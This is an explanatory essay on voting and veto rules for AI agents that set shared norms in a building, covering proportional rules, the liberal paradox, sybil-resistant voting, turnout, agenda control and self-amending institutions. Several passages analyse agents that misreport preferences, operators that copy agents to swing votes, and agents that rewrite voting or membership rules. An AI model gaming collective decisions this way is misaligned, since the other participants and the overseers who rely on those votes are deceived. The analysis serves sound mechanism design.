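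Casella and colleagues measured total welfare as the gain over random decisions, as a share of the greatest possible gain. With shared priorities, storable votes beat majority voting by 2 percentage points on average, although theory predicted 7. With separate priorities, they did worse by 10 points, close to the predicted 9. The minority therefore gained with little loss to the group, but total welfare rose only slightly, and only when minority members agreed on what mattered most.

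Casella, Ehrenberg and two co-authors got a more favourable result from data on real voters' opinions. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (2008) estimates the effect of giving each voter a single bonus vote to use in a set of ballot contests. Where the minority felt especially strongly, it would have a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and total welfare would rise in 85 to 95 percent of those cases. Cumulative voting applies a similar idea to elections with several seats, by letting voters put all their votes on one candidate. Guinier recommended it for protecting minorities, and *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports both effects in a laboratory experiment.

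Storable votes require skill, because a minority that spread its bonus votes evenly over all the decisions would lose every one, just as under majority voting. Lackner counts this against them, since perpetual voting is meant to give minorities their share without any strategy. For agents, the choice between storable votes and a proportional rule depends partly on whether the stakes vary. If the four care equally about all ten norms, they gain nothing from choosing which ones to win, and a proportional rule gives them more.

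### Random dictatorship

A much simpler rule draws one agent at random for each norm and follows its vote. In the building, privacy then has a 40 percent chance of winning each norm, so the four agents who favor it win four norms on average. No agent can gain by lying, because an honest vote gets it what it wants if it is drawn, and its vote has no effect otherwise.

The number of norms the four win can vary widely around this average. They have only a 25 percent chance of winning exactly four, about a one in six chance of winning two or fewer, and the same chance of winning six or more. Over a thousand norms, luck would largely even out, so their share would almost always fall between 35 and 45 percent.

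Lackner tested a version of this rule in simulations where 20 voters, split into groups of 14 and 6, made 20 decisions. It gave fewer voters their fair share than most of the perpetual voting rules, and it distributed influence less equally. Lackner attributes the poor result partly to the short series of decisions, but considers short series realistic.

The greater danger is that a single draw may decide a serious matter. If one of ten agents wants the fire exits locked at night, random dictatorship has a 10 percent chance of locking them, even though the other nine object. Drawing lots seems acceptable for a long series of minor norms, where a bad result does little harm and later draws can compensate for it, but it is hard to defend for a norm that could get somebody killed.

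### Where proportional rules break down

Deterministic rules avoid the lottery but give agents a reason to lie. Under most proportional rules, a win uses up an agent's money or weight, so an agent does best when others use theirs on something it wants. Lackner calls this the free-rider effect.

Under equal shares, the four can gain by misreporting their views if the five agreed norms are decided before the five contested ones. If the four falsely oppose the agreed norms, these still pass by six to four, but the six pay for them alone and have only one unit left between them. The six can then buy one contested norm, and the four buy the other four instead of two. This is risky, because if two of the six did the same, a norm that all ten agents want would fail.

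Chandak and colleagues conclude that no proportional rule can prevent agents from gaining by lying, because other researchers have proved this for the special case in which the options and votes never change. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) treats the conflict between honesty and proportionality as only a conjecture. Either way, none of the deterministic proportional rules described here guarantees that agents will vote honestly. Random dictatorship does, but it is proportional only on average.

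Linked norms cause a different problem. The six might buy a norm that requires the cameras to record, and the four might later buy one that forbids anybody to store the footage. Each side gets the norm it paid for, but the second makes the first useless. Chandak and colleagues assume that decisions are independent and acknowledge that this does not fit many real cases. If the agents settle the norms one at a time, they can at least consider earlier results when they vote. A safety-first agent that expected to lose on storage could spend its money on the door locks instead.

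Small groups may be guaranteed nothing. In a building with a hundred agents and ten norms to decide, a cohesive group needs ten members to be guaranteed one decision, so a voting rule could decide every norm against a group of nine and still satisfy all the guarantees. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the required size were lowered by any fixed fraction of the number of members needed for one decision, there would be cases where no set of decisions could satisfy the guarantee. Deciding more norms does lower the required size. With twelve norms, a cohesive group of nine agents out of a hundred would be guaranteed one decision.

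Scattered agents are harder to protect because they don't form a group that could claim a share. Lackner gives an example in which no rule can protect every agent. Suppose 1,024 agents vote on ten norms, and each votes in a different one of the 1,024 possible ways. On every norm, each agent votes with half the group. Yet whatever the group decides, one agent will have voted against all ten decisions. A rule that took account of past results could make sure that this agent wins later, but could not prevent it from losing on all ten norms.

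Finally, proportional rules count decisions without regard to how bad the losing side finds them. Under equal shares, nine agents can decide nine norms and the lone dissenter decides the tenth, even if that norm concerns the fire exits. Lackner warns that fairness to every voter may be the wrong aim in high-stakes politics, particularly where some voters hold extreme views that are harmful to society. Proportional rules can also fail a minority, since the four might win their full share of four norms and still lose the one they cannot accept. Only a veto or a right attached to that norm would prevent this.

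## Can vetoes and rights protect what a minority cannot accept?

Suppose the six safety-first agents want the cameras to identify every face in the corridors, and the four privacy-first agents cannot accept this under any circumstances. Winning other norms won't compensate the four, so they need a way to block this one. A veto lets agents block a norm but not choose what happens instead, and a right gives one agent the final say over a matter of its own. Both can protect a minority from the worst outcomes, but a veto that is too strong gives the minority control, and rights are hard to assign when agents share equipment.

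### Supermajority rules

The simplest veto is a supermajority rule, which requires more than a bare majority to adopt or repeal a norm. If the building requires seven votes, the four can block any new norm because the other six are one vote short. The same threshold protects existing norms from repeal, as long as six votes are not enough to lower it.

The veto also lets the minority block norms it minds only slightly. If the building starts with no norms and the six agents propose ten, the other four can stop all ten. The cameras then stay off and the locks keep no log, as the four wanted. This is as one-sided as majority voting, except that six agents lose every time instead of four.

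A higher threshold can also hurt small groups. Suppose the ten agents form three blocs of four, four and two. Under majority rule, a norm needs six votes, so any two blocs can pass one, and the bloc of two is as useful an ally as either large bloc. If a norm needs seven votes, both large blocs must support it, and the small bloc's votes make no difference. Cases like this support McGann's defence of majority rule.

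In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose the voting threshold. They distinguished two kinds of cost that a member of a group expects from collective decisions. External costs come from other people's actions that the member can't directly control, such as a tax that pays for somebody else's road. Decision-making costs come from taking part, and are mainly the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

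The book's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* relates both costs to K, the number of members out of N who must agree. External costs fall as K rises and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly consents to a loss. Decision-making costs rise with K, steeply near unanimity. If a deal needs only six votes out of ten, the others can replace an agent that asks too much for its vote. But when all ten must agree, each agent can hold out for nearly the whole benefit of the deal, and many worthwhile deals fail.

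The best threshold is the K that minimises the sum of the two costs. For example, if requiring seven votes instead of six would reduce a member's expected external costs by 5 units and add 2 units of bargaining costs, the threshold should rise. It should stop rising when requiring another vote would add more to bargaining costs than it takes off external costs. Programs can exchange offers very quickly, which removes much of the delay in bargaining, but a program can still gain by holding out, just as a person can.

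Different subjects need different thresholds. When a decision would change established personal or property rights, Buchanan and Tullock expect external costs to stay high until nearly everyone has to agree. Their example is changing the permitted use of land, which may require near-consensus among nearby property owners. Lower thresholds suit routine matters such as fire hazards and mosquito control. The building could similarly require nine votes for a norm that identifies individuals and six for one about lift schedules.

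Like the Rae-Taylor theorem, this reasoning works best for members that don't yet know which side they will be on. It also understates the risk of requiring unanimity when inaction does harm. For example, a single privacy-first agent that keeps the cameras off harms every agent that later needs a recording of a break-in.

### Individual rights and the liberal paradox

A right protects an agent no matter how many others disagree. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of someone who prefers pink walls to white ones, and says society should let him have pink walls even if most people would like them white. In the building, each tenant's agent could have the final say over the lights, sensors and cameras inside that tenant's own office.

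Sen proved that even a very weak commitment to such rights can conflict with what everyone wants. No rule for ranking a group's options can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Universal domain, as in May's theorem, with each member now ranking the options.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two members each have the final say over at least one pair of options, so the group ranks that pair as they do.
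- The weak Pareto principle: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Acyclicity: the group's preferences never go round in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) spells out their preferences:

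| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. Prude would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

If only Lewd's reading is in question, Lewd should decide, so the group must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". If only Prude's reading is in question, Prude should decide, so the group must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle the group must rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, it ranks another one higher.

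Two tenants with one spare camera could have the same problem. The safety-first tenant's agent most wants the camera in the privacy-first tenant's office, which has none, then in its own office, and last in a cupboard. The privacy-first agent prefers the cupboard, then its own office, where it controls the footage, and last the other tenant's office. Each agent has the final say over its own office, and their preferences match those of Lewd and Prude.

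One way to avoid the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle is to restrict the preferences the rule has to handle. Lewd and Prude have meddlesome preferences, since each cares a great deal about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, the conflict would not arise. A designer could tell agents to ignore what happens in other tenants' offices, but that would defeat the purpose of a privacy-first agent whose owner visits those offices.

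Another solution is to let people waive a right when using it would backfire, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974. Prude has a right to insist that nobody read the book rather than read it himself. But if he uses that right, Lewd can use his to read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right, and the circle disappears. Prude then reads a book he would like nobody to read, although both prefer this to Lewd reading it.

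One can also give up the Pareto principle when a unanimous preference rests on meddling, and refuse to act on that preference. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, but each keeps control over what they read.

Other critics, including the economists Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, object to the way Sen describes rights. On their view, a right gives someone control over certain actions and does not determine how a group should rank whole outcomes. Lewd and Prude each decide whether to read the book, and the outcome follows from their choices. No cycle arises because the group never has to rank anything. If both exercise their rights, however, Lewd reads the book, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

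According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights and the Pareto principle can conflict even if the theory allows for people who describe and understand the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would ease the conflict.

Treating a right as control over particular devices seems the most workable approach for agents, because it never produces a contradiction and lets agents trade away a right when both sides gain. For example, the two tenants' agents could agree to put the spare camera in the privacy-first office, and each could easily check that the other had kept the agreement.

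Rights of this kind protect even a single agent, which proportional rules often can't do. But they cover only matters that belong to one agent, and the corridor cameras film everyone. Giving decisions to smaller groups helps a little. *When Should the Majority Rule?* describes how federalism protects local majorities from a national one. If the four privacy-first tenants shared a floor, they could ban face recognition there, but not in the lobby.

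### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

A veto can be partial. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) studied how a group can decide which options are acceptable, leaving the final choice among them for later. They call this collective consent. Each voter ranks the options and marks those she accepts, and the group may consent to all, some or none of the options.

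The simplest method is an approval threshold, under which an option passes if a fixed share of voters accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of rule that treats voters alike, treats equally ranked options alike, never penalises an option for gaining approval, and judges each option independently of the others. But a threshold only counts objections, so four agents that reject a norm for unrelated, minor reasons have the same effect as four that all consider it the worst on the list.

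The paper measures how well a rule protects minorities by their veto power, which is the share of options that a group of a given size can exclude however the others vote. Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that if a rule must always leave at least one option, a group of s out of n voters can exclude at most a share s/n of the options. The disapproval veto core gives every group exactly that much veto power.

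Suppose there are m candidate norms, and every member of a group of s agents prefers b of them to the norm in question. The group can block that norm if none of its members accepts it and

b/m > 1 − s/n

To block a norm, the four privacy-first agents must all prefer more than 1 − 4/10, or 60 percent, of the candidates to it. Suppose the ten candidates are all safety norms, and the four reject every one of them and rank them in the same order. They can block the norms they rank eighth, ninth and tenth, because they prefer at least seven of the ten candidates to each. They can't block the seventh, because they prefer exactly 60 percent of the candidates to it. The three blocked norms might be face recognition, sound recording in meeting rooms and keeping footage for a year, and the other seven remain available.

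The four don't have to agree on the order of the bottom three. The calculation is the same as long as each of them prefers the other seven to all three. But if they disagree about which norms are the worst three, they can block fewer.

The disapproval veto core has a weakness of its own, which is that a norm can pass even if few agents accept it. Doubling everyone's veto power would fix this, because a norm would then need the approval of at least half the agents, but it would also double the power of very small groups. Dong and colleagues instead propose the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the size of the objecting group with a, the number of agents that accept the norm. The condition becomes

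b/m > 1 − s/a

If the other six accept all ten norms, the right-hand side for the four is 1 − 4/6, or a third. The four can then block their bottom six norms, since each ranks below at least four others. In general, a minority of s agents out of n has a veto power of s/(n − s), which is close to s/n for small minorities and approaches 2s/n for minorities of nearly half the agents.

The table shows how many of the ten norms a group can block if it rejects all ten and ranks them alike, and every other agent accepts all ten:

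| Size of the group | At least half must approve | At least seven must approve | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

With a threshold of seven, one more member takes a group from no power to complete power. Under the two veto cores, a group's power grows gradually with its size, and even the largest minority in the table has to put up with some norms it dislikes.

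These vetoes work well only if the list of options includes a compromise. Suppose the only options are recording and not recording, and each side rejects the other's choice. Under the disapproval veto core, the four prefer half of the options to recording, which is not enough to block it. The six prefer half of the options to not recording, and they can block it because their threshold is 40 percent. The cameras therefore record, as they would under majority voting. Under the approval-weighted version, each side can block the other's choice, so no option remains.

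A third option could be to record only at night, which all ten agents accept as their second choice. The four then prefer two of the three options to constant recording, and because two thirds is more than 60 percent, they can block it. The six can block the option of not recording, so both veto cores leave only night-time recording. A simple approval threshold of one half would also have allowed constant recording.

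The six can also weaken the veto by adding norms to the list. If they add ten that the four find even worse than the original ten, there are twenty candidates and the four can block seven. The four use all seven blocks on the new norms, so the original ten all get through, including face recognition, along with the three least bad of the new ones. Agents that rely on a proportional veto therefore also need some control over what goes on the list.

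### How often majority approval fails a minority

Dong and colleagues tested seven rules on five sets of elections. In the first, people ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag answers as unacceptable. The second contained 600 synthetic elections with 50 voters and five candidates each. The third came from surveys held around nine real political elections. The fourth contained simulated votes on possible kidney recipients, based on 301 people's views about who should get a kidney. The fifth used the Moral Machine data, with 137 countries voting on 100 policies.

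The disapproval Smith set compares options in pairs and keeps those that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. In each pair, a voter who accepts only one option counts for that option, and a voter who rejects both counts for the one she dislikes less. Average satisfaction keeps an option if its average score exceeds the voters' average threshold for accepting an option. Least total disapproval picks the options that fall short of voters' thresholds by the smallest total amount.

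The table gives the number of elections in which each rule let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block:

| Rule | AI answers (319) | Synthetic (600) | Political (9) | Kidneys (60) | Moral Machine (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half approve | 50 | 115 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
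| Disapproval Smith set | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average satisfaction | 12 | 3 | No figure | 27 | 0 |
| Least total disapproval | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The veto cores have zero violations by definition, because the test counts an option as a violation when the disapproval veto core would block it. In the first row, majority approval overrode a minority with a valid veto in 16 percent of the elections on AI answers and 62 percent of those on kidneys. In the elections on AI answers, which had four options, a veto required more than a quarter of the participants to reject the same answer and rank it last.

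Majority approval caused no violations in the political elections or the Moral Machine data. Every Moral Machine election had at least one policy that all the countries accepted, which suggests that their views were not very polarised. The political surveys are weaker evidence, because many voters ranked only their favourite candidates, while a veto depends on which ones they like least.

The disapproval veto core also let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted. This happened in 52 of the elections on AI answers and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine election. In the typical political election, only 4 percent of voters approved of the least popular option it let through. The approval-weighted version never let through an option with less than half the voters' approval, as its definition guarantees. For the building, this version looks like the better rule, provided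 that the agents can manage without a norm when no option passes. All of these tests assume honest votes, and Dong and colleagues leave strategic voting as an open question.

### Shared photographs

Photographs on social media raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because one picture can expose several people but the site usually lets the uploader decide who sees it. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such and Criado, 2015) describes a mediator program that proposes a settlement when the people in a picture disagree about whether a particular viewer should see it.

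The mediator follows three principles. It should not share a picture if that would harm someone in it. If sharing would harm nobody and matters to somebody, it should share the picture. Otherwise it should follow the majority.

To apply these principles, the mediator estimates how willing each person is to give way. It assumes that a picture is more sensitive for someone who shares it only with close friends. The sensitivity S is the closeness that a viewer needs under that person's settings, averaged over groups such as friends and family. The importance I is the gap between this cut-off, for the viewer's own group, and the viewer's actual closeness. With closeness on a scale from 0 to 5, the willingness to give way is

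W = ½ × [(5 − I)/(5 + I) + (5 − S)/(5 + S)]

and any value above 0.5 counts as high. The mediator then applies three concession rules:

- "I do not mind": a person whose willingness is high gives way.
- "I understand": a person who strongly wants to share gives way to someone who strongly objects.
- "No concession": anyone else sticks to their choice.

If everyone's willingness is high, the majority decides and the uploader breaks ties.

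In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both appear in a picture. Bob wants Eve and Frank to see it, and Alice doesn't. The most distant friend Alice allows to see it has a closeness of 2, so her S is 2. Eve's closeness to Alice is 1, so I is 1 and Alice's willingness W is about 0.55, which is high. Bob's willingness is low because Eve is one of his closest friends, so the mediator lets Eve see the picture. Frank is a stranger to Alice and not especially close to Bob. Alice's willingness is only 0.43 for him and Bob's is high, so the mediator keeps Frank out. If each person had a veto, neither Eve nor Frank would have seen the picture, and a vote between Alice and Bob would have tied.

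Alice could still get Eve excluded by misreporting her preferences. If she also claimed to object to Dan, the friend with a closeness of 2, her cut-off would rise to 4 and her willingness over Eve would fall to about 0.18. The mediator would then treat both her and Bob as feeling strongly about Eve, and would side with the objector. But it would also exclude Dan, and Alice wants him to see the picture. Exaggerating therefore has a drawback here that it would not have in a system that simply asks people how much they care.

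Such and Criado tested the mediator on 50 people, who each considered ten scenarios. Participants imagined being a particular person in a photograph and chose who should see it. They then learned that the others in the photograph disagreed about one viewer, and said whether they would give way. The mediator's predictions matched their answers most often. A veto for anyone who objected came second, majority voting third and letting the uploader decide last.

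The veto did better than majority voting because participants were often willing to give up sharing a picture that could harm someone else. The veto did worse than the mediator because people who objected sometimes didn't feel strongly. "No concession" applied in 217 of the 500 scenarios, "I do not mind" in 172 and "I understand" in 111. The mediator did about equally well in each group.

The scenarios were imaginary, so participants risked no real embarrassment. A mediator that imitates people's behaviour may also treat them unfairly, because it will ask for the most concessions from those who give way too easily. The study does show that people don't treat every objection as a veto, and that they often don't think a majority's wish to share is enough to justify sharing.

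The mediator's preference for refusal makes sense for photographs because not sharing one usually does little harm. The four privacy-first agents could likewise argue that the cameras should stay off whenever both sides feel strongly. But the other six could answer that refusing to record is not harmless, because a missing recording might let an attacker go free. To choose a default for the building, the agents would first have to agree on whether it is worse to record wrongly or to fail to record when they should, which is much of what divides them.

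## Who gets a vote, and who may change the voting rule?

Every six-four result so far assumes that all ten agents vote and nobody else does. If the operator of one privacy-first agent starts three more copies of it, the privacy side wins all ten norms by seven votes to six. Without any copies, the privacy side also wins, by four votes to three, if three of the safety-first agents fail to vote. No agent's values change in either case. An agent that can influence who votes, what the group votes on or how it counts the votes may be able to change the result without persuading anyone.

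### Duplicate and absent voters

Computer scientists call a fake or duplicate voter a sybil. Sybils are a particular problem for agents because programs are easy to copy, and May's anonymity condition gives each copy the same weight as any other voter. How much the copies gain depends on the aggregation rule. Three copies give the privacy side seven of thirteen votes. Under majority voting, that raises its share from no norms to all ten. Under a proportional rule, its share rises from four norms to about 5.4. An arbitration operator gives each side five norms with or without the copies.

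Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, studied a way to protect majority voting against duplicate voters. Their rule adds some virtual votes for the status quo and then counts as usual, with ties going to the status quo. They want the rule to satisfy safety, which means that a change passes only if most genuine voters, including the absent ones, favour it. They also want liveness, which means that the genuine voters who take part can change the status quo if they all want to, even if every duplicate votes against them.

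Let σ be the duplicates' share of all voters, and μ the share who are genuine but don't vote. Some number of virtual votes achieves both properties exactly when

3σ + 2μ < 1

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better if it has to work whoever stays away. When everyone votes, duplicates must make up less than a third of the electorate, which is also the limit that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) gives. For the building, the numbers are:

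| Situation | 3σ + 2μ | Virtual votes needed for safety | Most virtual votes that allow liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, everyone votes | 0.69 | 3 | 6 |
| No copies, three agents absent | 0.60 | 3 | 6 |
| Three copies and three absent | 1.15 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the cameras are already recording. With three copies and full turnout, three virtual votes keep them recording by nine to seven. With three safety-first agents absent and no copies, three virtual votes keep them recording by six to four. If both problems occur, safety requires six virtual votes. But then the seven genuine agents present could not change anything even if they all agreed, because the three copies and six virtual votes would outvote them.

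In large populations, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1 if the absent voters are a random sample of the genuine ones. The building's figure would then be 0.92, just within the limit, but its three absent agents all come from the safety side, so they are not a representative sample.

Virtual votes also help whichever side benefits from the status quo. If the cameras were already off, the three copies and three virtual votes would keep them off by ten votes to six, even though most genuine agents want them on. The rule still counts as safe, because safety only restricts changes. In effect it is a supermajority rule, since a change needs nine of the thirteen votes cast.

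### Small active groups

A program may miss a vote because it is offline or because its owner doesn't want to pay for the computing needed to evaluate a norm. Low turnout is normal among people. *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) lists typical turnouts of 52 to 62 percent in American presidential elections, 73 percent on American company boards, and 1 to 14 percent in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Even on company boards, more than 3 percent of decisions would flip if every member voted, according to one estimate cited in the paper.

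Absent voters can't change the result if they number fewer than the winning margin. The margin in the building is two votes, so one absence makes no difference, two can produce a tie, and three can let the minority win.

An obvious remedy is a participation quorum. If eight agents must take part, the four-three vote doesn't count. But the four privacy-first agents can then block any norm by staying away, because the remaining six fall short of the quorum. *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) discusses this tactic, known as quorum busting. The voting rule could instead require six votes in favour however many agents take part, but then, as *Measuring social consensus* (2024) points out, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Under either rule, the status quo continues when too few agents vote.

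Meir also considers drawing a small random sample of voters. People often abstain from large votes because a single vote hardly matters, but each vote counts for much more in a small sample. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) derives a limit of 1/ε² on the sample size that keeps everyone voting, where ε is the expected margin under full participation. For a population split 60 to 40, ε is 0.2 and the limit is 25 voters. A sample of 25 produces the majority's choice about 84 percent of the time, and a sample of three about 65 percent. If the first count is close, a second round can reduce the risk of a minority win. Meir treats such wins as distortions to avoid, but a persistent minority might welcome them because sampling, like random dictatorship, lets it occasionally win when it would always lose a full count.

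Delegation lets voters be counted when they are absent. If the three absent agents each passed their vote to a safety-first agent that was present, the building's vote would again be six against four. The delegate can also be a program that votes on the absent voter's behalf. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) found that absences made series of votes less fair, but that with artificial delegates fairness stayed relatively stable until more than half the voters were absent. Meir would not use machine delegates for presidential elections and worries that they would reduce people's engagement and accountability, though this is less of a concern when the voters are already programs.

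Meir suggests giving each delegate a weight equal to the square root of its number of followers, to stop a few delegates from becoming too powerful. This would work badly for programs, because an operator could gain influence by splitting one delegate into several copies. A delegate with 25 followers would have a weight of 5, while two delegates with 12 each would have a combined weight of about 6.9.

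Abstention can also affect which proposals reach a vote. In the Hotelling–Downs model, two candidates choose positions on a line and everyone votes for the nearer one, so both candidates move to the median voter's position. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) lets people abstain unless the difference between the candidates is worth more to them than the cost of voting. If voters' positions and costs are both spread evenly, the candidates settle a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line. Wolf and Meir find that the candidates move apart because turnout depends on how much they differ, and that low turnout alone doesn't have this effect. Two agents competing to write a camera policy could have the same reason to avoid the middle.

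### Agenda power

Even when everyone votes, the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose the cameras record, and the agents have three proposals for the footage. "Day" keeps it for a day and "Month" keeps it for a month, and both let the guards view it. "Sealed" also keeps it for a month, but encrypts it so that only investigators can open it after an incident. The safety-first agents disagree among themselves, because three worry most about tampering and three about how fast the guards can respond.

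| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four privacy-first | Day | Sealed | Month |
| Three worried about tampering | Sealed | Month | Day |
| Three worried about response times | Month | Day | Sealed |

Day beats Sealed by seven to three, Sealed beats Month by seven to three, and Month beats Day by six to four. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Each agent has a consistent ranking, but the group doesn't. If the agents vote on two proposals and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result:

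| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day against Sealed | Day | Day against Month | Month |
| Sealed against Month | Sealed | Sealed against Day | Day |
| Month against Day | Month | Month against Sealed | Sealed |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner by saving that option for the last vote. A privacy-first agent who set the order would start with Sealed against Month, and Day would win.

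That plan fails if the other agents think ahead. They can see that in the second vote Day would beat Sealed but lose to Month, so the first vote is in effect a choice between Day and Month. The three agents that prefer Sealed then vote for Month, and Month wins. But the agent in charge can think ahead too. If it holds back Sealed until the second vote instead, the first vote is in effect a choice between Sealed and Day, and Day wins by seven to three. Strategic voting changes which order the agent in charge should choose, but doesn't remove its power over the outcome.

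This power can grow when there are more options. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when options differ in two or more ways, such as how long to keep footage and who may view it, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any option to any other, unless one option beats all the rest.

The agents can avoid choosing an order by submitting complete rankings. When three proposals form a cycle, Schulze's method uses those rankings to find the narrowest majority and sets it aside. Here, the narrowest is the six-four majority for Month over Day, so Day wins. However, an agent that controls the list of proposals can still change the winner by removing Sealed, because Month would then beat Day by six to four.

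Meir and colleagues describe a more cautious rule that keeps the status quo unless one option beats every other option. This stops anyone from exploiting a cycle, but it favours whichever side benefits from the status quo.

This kind of agenda power helps a minority only if the majority is divided. If all six safety-first agents ranked Month first, that option would win in any order.

### Institutions that rewrite their own rules

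Agents that dislike a result may try to change the procedure that produced it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed shared resources under rules they made themselves, distinguished three levels of rules. In the building, "the cameras must record" is an operational rule. "Norms pass by majority" is a collective-choice rule, which governs how the group selects operational rules. A constitutional rule determines who may set the collective-choice rules and how. Lower-level rules are easier to change, and the group changes them while keeping the higher-level rules fixed.

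*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turned this idea into a formal model for agents. It used a framework that Artikis had developed for changing a system's rules while the system runs. Agents carrying out an ordinary procedure can start a "meta-protocol" to modify it, and a further procedure to modify the meta-protocol. "Transition protocols" specify who may start such a change, what role each agent plays and which parts of the rules can change. The framework also defines a distance between versions of the rules, and a designer can make some versions unreachable from others.

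In one example, agents share a resource such as a reservoir. They first vote on a method for counting votes, such as plurality or Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. They then use that counting method to choose an allocation method, such as rationing or taking turns. An agent in the role of "head" applies the allocation method to the members' requests. The rule for the first vote and the identity of the head are fixed.

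A vote on the counting method can determine later results. In the footage example, Day would win a plurality vote because it has four first choices and the other proposals have three each. But six agents prefer Month to Day. If a majority chooses the counting method, those six can pick one that elects Month. Adding more levels of voting therefore doesn't protect the four who prefer Day if the same six are the majority at every level.

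Ostrom also identified eight principles that enduring institutions tended to follow. Pitt and colleagues formalised six of them: clear membership, rules suited to local conditions, participation by those affected, accountable monitoring, graduated sanctions, and quick, cheap ways to resolve disputes. A seventh, that outsiders should respect the institution's right to govern itself, held automatically because they did not model outside authorities. They left the remaining principle, about institutions nested inside larger ones, for later work.

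They report that in simulations the principles helped institutions endure, as measured by longevity and membership, and conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring institutions of this kind. That is a strong conclusion from simulated agents with no outside authority to interfere. Endurance also doesn't imply fairness, since an institution could last indefinitely while the same four members lost every vote, as long as they had no better alternative.

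Whoever controls membership can also take away a minority's votes. In the model, an agent joins by meeting set criteria or convincing a gatekeeper, and a single official or a vote of the members can exclude an agent that breaks the rules. If the building let its members vote on exclusion, the six could pass a norm that the four cannot comply with, such as a duty to share their tenants' access records, and then expel them for breaking it. A minority therefore needs protection for its membership as well as a share of the decisions.

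### Self-stable voting rules

If agents can change the voting rule, some rules will not last. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) model agents who vote on proposals to change the status quo, under a rule that sets how many votes a proposal needs. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative rule would get enough votes under the current rule to replace it.

Suppose the building has no norms yet and every proposal is a safety norm. The six want a threshold of six votes or fewer, and the four want at least seven. A threshold of six is self-stable because the four don't have enough votes to raise it. A threshold of seven is also self-stable, because the six are one vote short of lowering it. The rule the building happens to start with will therefore last, and it determines which side wins every vote.

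If the agents don't yet know which side they will be on, however, the Rae-Taylor theorem implies that ten interchangeable agents that care only about their expected number of wins would all prefer a bare majority to a threshold of seven. They would therefore vote unanimously to drop the threshold, which would later have protected four of them.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one example, five agents vote independently. Three support each proposal with probability 2/3, one with probability 1/2 and one with probability 0.3. If all defeats are equally bad, the first three prefer a threshold of two votes, and the other two prefer three votes to two. When the threshold is two, those two agents have enough votes to raise it to three. The other three then have enough votes to lower it to two again. Thresholds of one, four and five are also unstable, because all five agents would vote to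 change a threshold of one or five, and four of them would vote to change a threshold of four.

A separate rule for amendments solves this problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable combination of an ordinary voting rule and an amendment rule always exists. For example, the group can require unanimity for amendments and start with a threshold that the agents would not all agree to replace. But a stable rule can also keep a persistent minority on the losing side. If the building requires six votes to pass a norm and seven to change its voting rule, neither side can change the rule alone, and the four continue to be outvoted.

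### AgentCity

Another way to stabilise the rules is to put some of them beyond the agents' control. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose this for agents that have different owners and work together over the internet. Agents make the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans adjudicate. The agents write their rules as smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which is a shared record that anyone can read.

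The contracts have three tiers. Humans write the foundational contracts, which set the system's purpose and hard limits, and agents cannot change them. Meta-contracts set the procedures, including those for making rules. Operational contracts cover particular tasks, and agents decide their terms, such as budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Humans keep control of the minimum quorum, the deposits agents must put down and the formula for updating their reputations, so agents cannot rewrite the standards the system uses to evaluate them.

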